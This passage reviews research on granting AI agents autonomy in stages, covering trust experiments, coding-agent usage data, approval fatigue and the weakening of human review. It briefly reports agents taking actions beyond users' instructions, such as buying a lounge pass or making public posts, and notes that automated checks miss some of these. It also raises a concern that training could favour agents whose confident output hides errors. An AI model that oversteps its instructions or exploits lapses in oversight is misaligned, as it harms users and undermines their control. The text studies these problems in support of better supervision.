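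People can also grow more comfortable with a system while they still approve everything it does. In *DoubleAgents*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that organizes seminars by email. Ten people used it for about an hour on each of two consecutive days to schedule four simulated speakers on four dates. They reviewed its plans and drafts, and the system turned their corrections into rules and templates for later use.

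Over the two days, participants' comfort with letting the agent draft emails rose from about 5.7 to 6.8 out of 7. Their comfort with letting it also send them rose from about 3 to 4.3, and their self-rated reliance on it rose from 4.9 to 5.75. One participant expected to step in often at first and then let the agent act more freely once it had proved consistent, which is effectively staged autonomy. There were exceptions to these increases, such as participants' willingness to let it send clarifying questions by itself, which hardly rose.

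Participants became more comfortable with the agent, but this isn't evidence that staging works, because no group started with an agent that could send email freely. The agent was also adapting to its users, so they may have become more comfortable because its drafts improved. Long and colleagues separately tested the component that spots unusual requests, and it was right in about 93 percent of 100 test scenarios. Asking participants to estimate that figure would have given some measure of how well calibrated their trust was.

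Two organizers later used the agent for three real events, after at least two practice sessions in simulation. They still approved every action, so the agent never became fully autonomous. One organizer thought the simulation was essential but had to return to it during a real event because things came up that the practice had missed.

Trust may depend on how many separate encounters people have with a system, as well as how long they spend with it. Proctor (2023), in *Building Trust in Highly Automated and Autonomous Vehicles*, gave 40 people 32 minutes each in a slow driverless pod. Half took eight four-minute trips, and half took four eight-minute trips. The first group reported consistently higher trust. However, Proctor gives no significance tests, and the first group also rated the pod twice as often, because everyone filled in a questionnaire after each trip. If the effect is real,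 the decisive trial should count encounters as well as hours, because Ruth deals with her agent every time it asks for approval, while Omar might check his once a day.

The same series of trials gives some support to starting with easy trips. The pod stopped abruptly just short of what looked like a solid wall, on the first trip for one group of 25 people and on the fifth for another. Trust took about seven trips to recover in the first group but recovered almost immediately in the second. Both groups gave the same ratings by the ninth trip.

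### When an aid gets better or worse in steps

A developer may improve an agent during a staged introduction, so that the user meets its weakest version first. Two experiments tested how such a sequence affects trust. In both, people judged whether a picture contained more orange or more blue, with help from an automated aid. Over six blocks of 50 pictures, the aid's reliability rose from 50 percent, which is chance level, to 100 percent in steps of ten points for one group, and fell from 100 to 50 percent for the other.

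Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, analysed results from 80 people, who were not told whether their answers were correct. Trust did not differ between the groups and did not follow the aid's reliability. People's behaviour followed it a little more closely. When the aid disagreed with their first answer, they tended to switch to its answer more often as it improved and less often as it got worse. These two trends differed significantly, although neither was significant alone.

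Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, told people the correct answer after every picture. Trust still did not follow reliability, although this feedback should have made calibration easier. The group that began with a perfect aid trusted their aid more throughout than the other group did. In the last block, their aid was no more accurate than a coin toss, yet they trusted it more than the other group trusted an aid that was always right.

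That would be a failure of calibration, with a first impression persisting through 250 pictures of contrary evidence. The experiment needs repeating before anyone builds on the result. The statistical test has 452 degrees of freedom although only 80 people took part, which suggests that the analysis treated repeated ratings from one person as independent. The difference is therefore probably less certain than it looks. Holland and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment of this kind in which trust fell in both groups, so three similar experiments have produced three different patterns.

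Driving research is mixed too. According to *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), drivers' trust came to match the car's performance regardless of their starting condition, but a second measure of trust still reflected that condition.

In these studies, the aid's quality changed while its permissions stayed the same, so they don't test staging directly. If first impressions do last, they could hurt a staged scheme by leading users to trust the agent too much or too little. Ruth might form a high opinion of the agent on easy emails and keep that opinion when the work gets harder, or she might see a poor early version and go on checking its work long after an update has fixed the problems.

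The table compares the studies against the requirements of the decisive trial. None of them introduced a system in stages to one group and all at once to another, then measured over-reliance and under-reliance once both groups were using it at full autonomy.

| Study | Did anyone start with high or full autonomy? | What the researchers measured | Lasting difference between groups? |
|---|---|---|---|
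| Pan and colleagues | Half did, after practice at lower levels | Trust and workload | No effect of order |
| Chen and colleagues | No, people could always step in | Trust and interventions | Not tested after the last object |
| Ebnali and colleagues | Everyone, with or without training | Trust, knowledge and takeovers | Trust no longer differed by the third block |
| Large and colleagues | Everyone, on the automated stretch | Trust, attention and steering | No staged group |
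| Long and colleagues | No, people approved actions throughout | Comfort and self-rated reliance | No comparison group |
| Proctor | Everyone | Trust | More trips, higher trust up to the last trip |
| Holland and colleagues | No, the aid only gave advice | Trust and switching to the aid's answer | None in trust |
| Holland and Neyedli | No, the aid only gave advice | Trust and accuracy of answers | Trust differed to the end |

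### Gradual and sudden increases between people

The best controlled comparison of a gradual and a sudden start concerns trust between people. In *One Step at a Time*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2020) put 256 people, mostly students in Beijing, into groups of four to play a game. In each period, every player received 20 points and chose whether to put a fixed stake into a joint project. If all four contributed, each got back twice the stake. If anyone held back, those who had contributed lost their stakes. Players could not talk and learned only whether all four had contributed.

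A player who contributes a stake S ends up with 20 + S if the other three also contribute, and 20 − S if they don't. If the chance that all three contribute is p, the average result is

20 + S(2p − 1)

A player who holds back always ends with 20 points, so contributing earns more on average when p, the chance that all three others contribute, is above one half. If the others decide independently, each must be more than about 79 percent likely to contribute, since 0.79 cubed is roughly one half. This threshold does not depend on the stake, so a low stake helps only by changing what players expect of each other, because it is easier to believe that three strangers will risk 2 points than 14.

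From the seventh period on, every group played for 14 points. The groups differed in how they got there.

| Stake in periods 1 to 6 | Groups that succeeded in period 7 | Groups that succeeded in period 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 points throughout | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 2 points throughout | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 2 points, rising by 2 each period to 12 | 66.7% | 61.1% |

With 18 groups in each row, groups with a gradual increase clearly did better than those with a constant high stake (p < .01 over the last six periods). Their advantage over groups that jumped suddenly from 2 to 14 is less certain (p = .06). Still, among groups that succeeded in period 6, over 90 percent of those with a gradual increase succeeded again in period 7, compared with fewer than half of those that faced the jump. A low start seems to have helped much less when followed by a big step. By analogy, having Ruth approve every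 draft for two months and then freeing the agent completely might lose much of what the slow start gained.

The analogy fails because trust in this game helps to bring about the behavior that players expect. If all four players expect the others to contribute, they all contribute and earn more, so a method that raises trust also makes it more accurate. An agent doesn't make fewer errors because Ruth expects good work from it, so if staging raised her trust in the same way, it could simply make her over-reliant. The experiment also increased what players stood to lose without changing their power to decide.

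Ye and colleagues then mixed the players into new groups, which all played for 14 points from the start. In the first period, 86 percent of the players who had experienced the gradual increase contributed, compared with 74 percent of the others. But the players who had experienced the gradual increase earned no more than the others, and by the second period they were no more likely to contribute.

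The players had extended their trust from partners who deserved it to strangers who had not earned it. Ruth could make the same mistake when she replaces her agent or gives it a new kind of work. The players corrected their mistake within one period because they found out immediately that the project had failed, but Ruth may not hear about a wrong price for weeks.

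## How users of coding agents extend autonomy over time

Outside the laboratory, many people decide how much freedom to give an agent and revise that decision as they use it. The most complete records of these decisions come from coding agents, which read and edit files and run commands on a developer's computer.

### More auto-approval and more interruptions

In February 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of Claude Code, its coding agent. At the time, the agent asked for approval by default before every file change and command, a setting that Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) calls "purposefully conservative". Users could switch to full auto-approval whenever they liked, without having to meet any criteria first.

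People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20 percent of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Interruptions became more common too. People with about 10 sessions stopped the agent in 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9 percent. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.)

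Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

The shift to auto-approval probably doesn't explain the whole rise in interruptions. As users gain experience, auto-approval doubles from 20 to 40 percent of sessions, and the overall interruption rate rises from 5 to 9 percent of turns. If every session had the same number of turns and experience affected only how often people chose auto-approval, they would have to interrupt 21 percent of turns with auto-approval and 1 percent without it to produce that rise. A gap that wide seems unlikely. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

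Users don't always interrupt an agent because they caught a mistake. When Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by cause, it found that in 32 percent the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent the user already had enough help to continue alone. More interruptions are a sign that users are watching, but they don't show what share of the agent's errors users catch.

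### Whether people change or different people stay

The same figures could arise without anyone changing their habits. For example, 100 people might try the agent, of whom 20 auto-approve everything from the first day and 80 never do. If all 20 reach their 750th session but only 30 of the others do, the share of sessions with auto-approval rises from 20 to 40 percent. For differences in dropout to explain the whole increase, users who auto-approve would have to be about 2.7 times as likely as the others to reach their 750th session.

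People who reach 750 sessions are unusual. The auto-approval figures cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February, so anyone with 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day, weekends included. Auto-approval may make such totals possible. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) quotes an engineer who runs three or four sessions in parallel and checks on them when needed, which would be hard while approving every command.

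Full autonomy is also not the default, so users who wanted it from the start still had to discover the setting. Anthropic acknowledges that part of the increase may reflect this delay.

Data from Microsoft confirm that people who keep using a coding agent are not a random sample. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) covers tens of thousands of the company's engineers. Those who had submitted at least two code changes a week had 31 percent higher odds of continuing with GitHub's Copilot CLI than those who had submitted none. Engineers who had already used Copilot in their code editor had 12 to 15 percent lower odds of continuing. These differences are far smaller than a factor of 2.7, but they cover only the first two weeks of use, and the study did not examine preferences about autonomy.

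Developers seem to differ in how much autonomy they like to give agents. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers to rate the autonomy they gave agents in 11 kinds of work, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6 percent of the variation in ratings, and differences between kinds of work for only 2.1 percent. This makes it more plausible that people who keep using agents differ from those who stop. However, about 70 percent of the variation was explained by neither factor, and a single survey can't show how stable the preferences are.

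There is also evidence that individuals change. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) compared early and late decisions by people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. Over time, 52 percent became more likely to approve the code and 28 percent became less likely. Because the study compared each person with themselves, these changes can't be due to other people dropping out. However, approving finished code is different from letting an agent act alone.

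Both processes probably occur in Claude Code, in unknown proportions. Anthropic could separate them by reporting how the people who reached 750 sessions behaved in their first 50.

Even that wouldn't settle whether gradual autonomy calibrates trust. The analysis has no comparison group that started with full autonomy, and it doesn't measure whether anyone's trust matched the agent's reliability. Users who auto-approve more may have learned when the agent is dependable, or they may have stopped worrying about whether it is.

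Wu and colleagues looked for signs that developers who granted more autonomy made up for it with other checks, and found none. In 48 of 77 comparisons, more autonomy went with more frequent approval of actions without close review. They found no significant link between autonomy and the use of safeguards in any of 110 comparisons. They do not report whether these developers watched the agent more closely as it worked, the kind of supervision Anthropic describes.

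*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial, independent check on that. It collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share their logs. Over eight months, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote virtually all the retained code rose from under 20 to over 50 percent. Claude Code users interrupted only 3.5 to 5.2 percent of turns, and the rate stayed stable over time. That stability doesn't contradict Anthropic's figures, which compare users by experience, because a steady supply of newcomers could hold down the average. But these users mostly corrected the agent after it had stopped. They objected to its work or reported a failure in about 46 percent of turns, whether the agent had written all the code or only some of it. Correction at that stage would often come too late if the agent had, for example, sent an email.

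### Unused capacity for autonomy

Anthropic concludes that users give models less autonomy than the models can handle, which it calls a "deployment overhang". This is the best argument from field data against extending autonomy in slow steps. If an agent is already good enough to work alone, continuing to approve its actions takes time and gains little.

Part of the evidence that users extend autonomy over time is that the longest turns grew longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, then fell somewhat after mid-January. The rise was smooth, without jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic infers that existing models could already have worked for longer. But it also says that gradual improvements to the product may have contributed. Only one turn in a thousand is this long, and the median stayed at around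 45 seconds.

The other main evidence comes from Anthropic's own staff. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. People may have intervened less because the agent needed less help, so these figures don't show that it had unused capacity. To demonstrate this overhang, Anthropic would have to show that many of the remaining 3.3 interventions were unnecessary. The two figures also cover different sessions, since the success rate is for the hardest tasks only and the intervention count is an average over all sessions.

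Anthropic also cites an estimate by METR, an organization that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warns against comparing this directly with the length of turns, because the estimate concerns how long a person would need, not how long the agent runs. A success rate of one half is also a good reason to check the results. A half-hour review that catches every failure saves time on average if an unnoticed failure would waste more than an hour. Agents have improved since then, and Baumann and colleagues cite a later estimate of 12 hours. This strengthens the case for giving agents longer tasks, but the results still need checking because the estimate assumes the same success rate.

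More autonomy can come with problems that users don't notice right away. Baumann and colleagues ran an automated security scanner on the code in their dataset. Changes written almost entirely by agents introduced 0.47 security flaws per thousand lines, compared with 0.15 when people and agents shared the writing and 0.12 when people wrote everything. The projects may have differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that more human involvement would have prevented the flaws.

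Some users may also have good reasons not to grant more autonomy. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them grant more, 66 percent of the 175 usable answers mentioned reliability, and 59 percent mentioned firmer limits on what the agent can do, a clearer view of its actions or a way to undo them. A developer who can't undo a mistake may reasonably keep approving each action manually, even after correctly judging the agent to be reliable.

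The overhang argument is strongest for work that people can test and reverse, which includes much of programming. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 percent of agent actions through its public API, which other companies build on, are irreversible. It gives emailing a customer as an example. The argument counts against making a coding agent earn permission to edit files that the user can easily restore, but it gives Ruth little reason to stop reviewing price quotes.

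### Zup's account of its own agent

Developers at Zup, a Brazilian software company, extended autonomy in much the same way. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (Pinto, Camargo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with two modes. In approval mode it reads files freely but needs confirmation for every edit and command, and in autonomous mode it works with little interruption. The paper reports that developers begin in approval mode to see how the agent behaves, then switch as their confidence grows. Developers decide whether and when to switch. Pinto and colleagues consider approval mode an effective way to calibrate trust and the low-risk start critical for adoption.

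The four authors all work for Zup, so they know the agent well and have an interest in its success. Their account is good evidence of how the system works and what its builders noticed, and their openness about problems makes it more credible. But they don't say how many developers switched, how long it took or whether any switched back. They had no group that started in autonomous mode, and they didn't compare anyone's trust with the agent's performance. They therefore couldn't tell whether a developer had learned when to rely on the agent or had switched because the confirmations were tedious.

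The team found that blocking the agent from deleting files achieved little while it could still run commands, because a command can also delete files. In any staged scheme, a low autonomy level protects the user from an action only if it blocks every way the agent could take it.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5 percent of Claude Code's active command-line users had written their own rules by June 2026 to let some commands run without approval. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43 percent had rules that allowed, for example, anything written in Python. Anthropic considers such rules essentially equivalent to allowing any command, because a Python program can do almost anything that a command can. Some users who thought they were taking a small step may therefore have given the agent nearly full freedom.

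### What later usage data add

Anthropic's February figures compare people by how much they have used the agent, but knowledge of the task matters too. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which Claude rated each user's expertise at the task. A novice's prompt set off about five actions, and an expert's about 12. Much of this gap reflects differences in the work and the people. After Anthropic controlled for the type and value of the task, the user's occupation, the month and the model, each step up the five-point expertise scale was associated with 9 percent more actions, or about 41 percent more from novice to expert. Even this may overstate the role of expertise, because Claude rated people partly on how precisely they framed their instructions, and a precise instruction may give the agent more to do.

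An expert can hand over a lot of work to a coding agent on the first day, while someone with 750 sessions of experience may be a novice in the programming language they are using. A schedule that grants autonomy after a fixed number of sessions would hold back the expert and give the novice too much freedom.

The study also adds to the suspicion that people are more likely to leave if the agent works badly for them. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19 percent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else. But the study doesn't track individuals' progress or trust, so it can't show which of the two readings of the February data is correct.

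Use of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, suggests that people don't need long experience before they delegate large tasks. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that the share of individual users who had requested at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* puts the share at 25.6 percent by May. The number of weekly users grew more than fivefold between January and June, so most of June's users had started, or returned, within the previous five months. But these figures cover only the size of the task, and a user can delegate a large task and still approve every step.

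The biggest change since February is Claude Code's new default. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on most paid individual and team plans have started in "auto mode", in which an automated check reviews each action and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic made the change partly because it believed that users, who approved 97 percent of permission requests, often weren't reading them. Many users had already moved away from the old default, and in June a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

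Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. Approval requests were also interruptions, so the increase is weak evidence about trust. Anthropic also reports that among its business customers, auto mode users complete about 25 percent more code changes. This suggests that approving every action reduces developers' output, but the most productive developers may also be the most likely to choose auto mode.

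The customers Vorwerck interviewed still hold back some permissions. An engineer at Gusto, a software company, checks every action on live infrastructure by hand. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve emails or messages to other people. These customers set autonomy according to risk rather than raising it everywhere as their confidence grew. They may not be typical, because Anthropic chose them for a promotional article.

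The new default also makes a better test possible. People who joined in July and left the settings alone spent a few weeks approving each action before auto mode became the default, much as Ruth did. People who joined in late August had auto mode from their first session, like Omar, but with an automated check on the actions. Anthropic could have both groups judge the same outputs, as in the decisive trial, and compare them by join date, including people who changed their settings or quit.

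## How attention fades during supervision

Anthropic suspects that users approve requests without reading them, and the main objection to staged autonomy rests on the same concern. Low autonomy levels protect Ruth and teach her about the agent only while she reads its drafts, and a long run of good drafts gives her a reason to read less. If her attention falls faster than the agent's error rate, she will trust the agent most just as it gains the freedom to do more damage.

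An invented example shows how this could happen even if the agent never changes. It gets 6 percent of drafts wrong, and Ruth catches 80 percent of the errors when she reads with full care. After the first week she therefore puts its error rate at 4.8 percent. Suppose she then matches her care to the errors she expects, and catches fewer errors in proportion. In the second week she catches 64 percent of them, and her estimate falls to 3.8 percent. After week n, it is

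estimate = 6% × 0.8ⁿ

By week five she believes the agent gets about 2 percent of drafts wrong, which would meet the Digital Apprentice's ceiling for promotion. By week ten she believes it gets about 0.6 percent wrong. Her estimate starts to fall because she misses some errors without knowing it. A reviewer who caught every error at first would keep estimating 6 percent and would have no reason to check less carefully.

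### What approval rates can hide

Approval fatigue begins when users get too many requests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use AI agents for software work. One developer complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". The researchers then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. About a third said they had become less careful with requests over time, and a fifth approved by default. Nearly half believed they read requests carefully. People may not notice their own lapses, so these answers probably understate the problem.

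Reading less can also be a sensible use of limited attention. Someone who skims requests to read a file may still be supervising well if they look carefully at requests to delete one. In the same survey, 77 percent of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

Some requests also give even a careful reader little information about what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the request showed a command without its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains. Since every report describes a failure, the figures don't show how often approvals go wrong.

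Anthropic has published two approval rates for Claude Code. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the share of permission requests that users accept at 93 percent, and in August the company put it at 97 percent. Neither figure shows whether people were paying attention. Like Ruth's correction rate, the rejection rate depends on both the agent's errors and the share that the reviewer catches, so very different combinations give the same approval rate:

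| Bad requests | Share the reviewer catches | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | all | 97% |
| 9% | one third | 97% |
| 30% | one tenth | 97% |

The rise from 93 to 97 percent is just as ambiguous. Rejections more than halved, which could mean that the agent improved, that users grew careless, or both.

Users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3 percent of single requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinize plans more. That may well be true, but a plan also contains more to object to. If a plan has 16 steps and each has an independent 3 percent chance of being unacceptable, a reviewer who gives each step the same attention as a single request will reject about 39 percent of such plans. Users can also reject a workable plan because they prefer another approach.

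### Requests that people should have refused

A better test gives people something they should reject. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused.

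About 17 percent of testers refused the command when it appeared early in a session, and about 5 percent refused it after 50 or more requests. This is the most direct evidence that attention fades as people approve an agent's actions, although the testers who reached 50 requests may have included more people who clicked quickly from the start. Fading attention accounts for the smaller part of the failure, because about 83 percent of testers who saw the command early approved it before they had much time to tire.

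The testers worked in an artificial environment and had little to lose, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval. Real users may be more alert. If they caught only 13.6 percent of bad requests and never refused good ones, a 3 percent rejection rate would mean that 22 percent of all requests were bad, which seems far too high if "bad" means dangerous. Either people catch more in their own work, or they make most of their rejections for other reasons, such as not wanting a particular step.

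Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested a situation closer to Ruth's. The 113 participants, none of them from the software industry, supervised a simulated agent that handled email, a calendar and a trip. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action allowed 40 percent of these seven. Approval ranged from 88 percent for a call to confirm a flight to 21 percent for a public post announcing that the user was travelling.

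Some of those approvals were probably deliberate, since a user might welcome an unrequested call to the airport. But fatigue can't explain many of them, because participants spent less than two and a half minutes on all 18 decisions. Participants also reported high control over the agent, so Ruth could feel in charge while approving actions she never asked for.

### When less checking becomes complacency

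A user can become complacent even when the agent makes no requests for them to answer. Ruth, for example, might stop looking at the replies her agent sends without asking her. But according to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, definitions of complacency generally require that the person's performance suffers, not only that they check less. And under Lijo's model of checking costs, a reviewer who has correctly noticed that the agent makes fewer errors should spend less time on each output.

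Complacency is hard to identify from behaviour alone. *Habituation at the Gate* followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 percent, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient about all code.

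The paper favours habituation as an explanation, arguing that people with justified trust would approve more code but keep inspecting it as closely. That reasoning is weak because justified trust is a good reason to inspect less, and code that a reviewer approves usually needs fewer comments than code they want changed. The paper also acknowledges that it doesn't directly measure whether the agents' code improved, so the reviewers may have been complacent, well calibrated or a mixture of the two.

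Older research gives stronger reason for worry. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on people who monitor automated systems or receive advice from them. They concluded that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not overcome it. Ruth is in the situation they describe, because she reviews drafts between meetings and other work. Their conclusion also gives reason to doubt that two months of approving drafts will by itself make her a better supervisor.

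They distinguish complacency from automation bias, in which people rely on an imperfect aid and so miss problems it doesn't flag or follow its advice when it is wrong. Automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, so a second reviewer may be less of a safeguard than a company expects.

High reliability makes automation harder to monitor. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes research in which people detected more failures when the automation failed more often, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* adds that people can't sustain efficient attention for hours, and that operators of extremely reliable systems tend to underestimate the chance of failure.

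A less attentive reviewer can still let fewer errors through if the agent improves enough. If the agent gets 6 percent of drafts wrong and Ruth catches 80 percent of the errors, 1.2 percent of drafts go out wrong. If the agent improves to 1 percent and she catches only 20 percent of the errors, 0.8 percent go out wrong. But promotion gives the agent more consequential work, so the remaining errors could do more harm in total, and Ruth would be less likely to catch them.

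### Losing track and losing skill

Once the agent answers routine messages alone, Ruth starts to lose track of her own correspondence. A client may ring about a promise she has never seen. Researchers call this a loss of situation awareness, the ability to notice and understand what is going on. She also writes fewer replies herself, so in time she may become worse at judging the quality of the agent's replies.

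Lisanne Bainbridge described this trap in the 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. As *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarizes it, the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness decline. The operator is then least prepared to step in when intervention is most needed.

Mitchell and colleagues go further, arguing that supervising AI agents itself wears down the abilities that supervision requires, and that the design of current agents makes this worse. Their position paper draws on other people's research and reports no new experiment. That research includes an observational study of skill loss among doctors who had used AI in colonoscopies, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. In interviews, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful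 guide to what it would do.

The colonoscopy study is the most direct evidence on skill loss, but it is observational and can't firmly establish the cause. Reduced brain connectivity while writing an essay doesn't measure lasting ability. The interviews show that developers take shortcuts, but not that they once supervised more carefully. None of these studies tracked how many errors people catch over months of supervising an agent. The evidence supports Bainbridge's concern about unused skills better than the stronger claim that supervision causes the damage.

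Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop, though they don't claim to have observed it. Developers often train models on human feedback and judge agents partly by whether users approve of their work. If tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training could favour agents that produce them, which would make errors harder to notice.

They also respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes a long sequence of actions that the user has to follow as it unfolds. This difference explains why agents are harder to supervise, but it leaves open whether people improve with experience.

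Driving research offers a rare look at how supervision changes over weeks. Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023) studied this for the AAA Foundation, a US road safety research organization, in *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*. They gave 30 people cars that could hold their lane and adjust their speed but needed constant supervision. None of the drivers had used such automation before. The researchers tested them on the motorway, filmed their commutes for six to eight weeks, and then repeated the test.

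At first, driving with the automation took more mental effort than driving without it, a usability problem that any closely supervised stage might share. By the final test, the effort had fallen on easier roads, which the researchers interpret as a drop in attention. The cars also issued more warnings as the weeks went by, and drivers said they felt more comfortable letting the automation run without watching it closely. Yet they used it for a fairly steady share of their driving, a little over 70 percent, so measuring use alone would have missed the change in how they supervised it.

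Drivers also did more unrelated tasks as time passed, but the increase was not specific to automated driving, so Strayer and colleagues think it may reflect growing comfort with the cars in general. Drivers continued to use the automation less on demanding roads, which suggests that they kept some sense of its limits. The study summary reports no rise in crashes or missed hazards. The study is good evidence that drivers monitor less closely with experience, but not that they relaxed more than the car's reliability justified. Every car kept the same level of automation throughout, so the study can't show whether extending automation in steps would speed up or slow down this change.

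### Keeping reviewers attentive

Planted errors can show when a reviewer needs help, as well as correct the agent's record. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses one could take a break, change tasks or be retrained. They point to airport security, where researchers have long used artificial threats in X-ray images to measure baggage screeners' performance.

The method works better for a company than for one person. Reliably detecting a fall in Ruth's catch rate from 80 to 60 percent takes about 80 planted errors before the fall and another 80 after it. If she reviews 50 drafts a week and two of them contain planted errors, each set takes 40 weeks. A company could pool results from many reviewers, but that would measure the group's catch rate rather than Ruth's.

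Planted errors can also distort the trust they are meant to protect. Planting one in every 25 drafts adds four percentage points to the error rate a perfect reviewer sees. The software should reveal each planted error after Ruth decides, and leave it out of the agent's record. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge staff. A reviewer who expects this may learn to spot planted errors and neglect real ones.

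Another remedy is to ask for approval only for consequential actions. Most people in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they look harder at risky requests, which supports the idea. Yan's experiment is less encouraging. In one group, an AI model let eight of the 18 actions through and referred ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the user's instructions. Participants in this group spent about 12 seconds on each request, compared with 8 seconds for people asked to approve every action, but they still allowed 46 percent of the actions that went beyond their instructions.

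A third of the participants set their own rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. For 81 percent of these rules they chose to be asked each time, which postponed most of the decisions. They then approved 67 percent of the unrequested actions that their rules had left undecided. That figure isn't directly comparable with the others because it covers only those actions, but this group also blocked fewer of the seven actions overall than participants who were asked to approve every action.

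The experiment was too short to cause much fatigue, so it could hardly show the benefit of relieving it. It does suggest that people need a reason to doubt the action they are reviewing, as well as fewer requests. For Ruth's agent, the request "You didn't ask for this, and the client will see it" might help more than one that only described the message.

Reviewing a whole plan or a batch of finished work puts related actions side by side. Ruth might notice that two drafts promise the same afternoon to different clients, which she could miss if she approved them an hour apart. The high rejection rate for Claude's plans shows that people don't approve every plan they review. But participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* rarely recognized flawed plans, and an agent may depart from a plan after the user has approved it. Plan review is probably most useful for catching an unwanted approach early, with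 a later check on the actions that matter.

Including failures in training makes sense because a reliable agent may make too few mistakes in ordinary use for people to learn what they look like. Ruth could practise on drafts with old prices, missing answers and promises she can't keep, and learn after each one whether she had caught the problem. However, Parasuraman and Manzey found that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, which limits how much improvement to expect. They also found that simple practice doesn't cure complacency, though practice built around failures is different from practice in which they are rare. It would be worth testing whether any improvement lasts through the first few hundred uneventful drafts.

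Mitchell and colleagues also recommend breaks, rotation and regular work without AI to preserve people's skills. They acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance. These measures take time, so keeping reviewers alert may reduce the convenience that made the agent attractive.

### Whether immediate autonomy fares better

Omar can't tire of approving actions because he never has to approve any. If he has an automated check on his agent's actions, he may also be better protected than Ruth. In Anthropic's planted-command test, the check behind auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The human testers blocked only six that it had missed, so requiring both approvals would have raised the total to 943. In Yan's experiment, blocking everything the AI model referred to the user would have stopped all seven unrequested actions, but also three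 that the user needed.

Anthropic found a similar difference in real Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own settings and may have used them for different work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

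The check does not replace careful human review. In an earlier test on 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, the check missed 17 percent. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action, and it recommends human review for high-stakes infrastructure. Under full autonomy without any automated check, the user may discover a bad action only after it has done harm.

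Even a good check would protect Omar without teaching him much, because it would hide some of the agent's worst mistakes and he would get no practice in spotting the others. He might develop the habit of watching the agent and stepping in, as some experienced Claude Code users appear to have done, but nothing requires him to. Ruth has the chance to learn while she approves drafts, but like Omar, she will lose writing practice from the first day and be tempted to stop looking after the last promotion.

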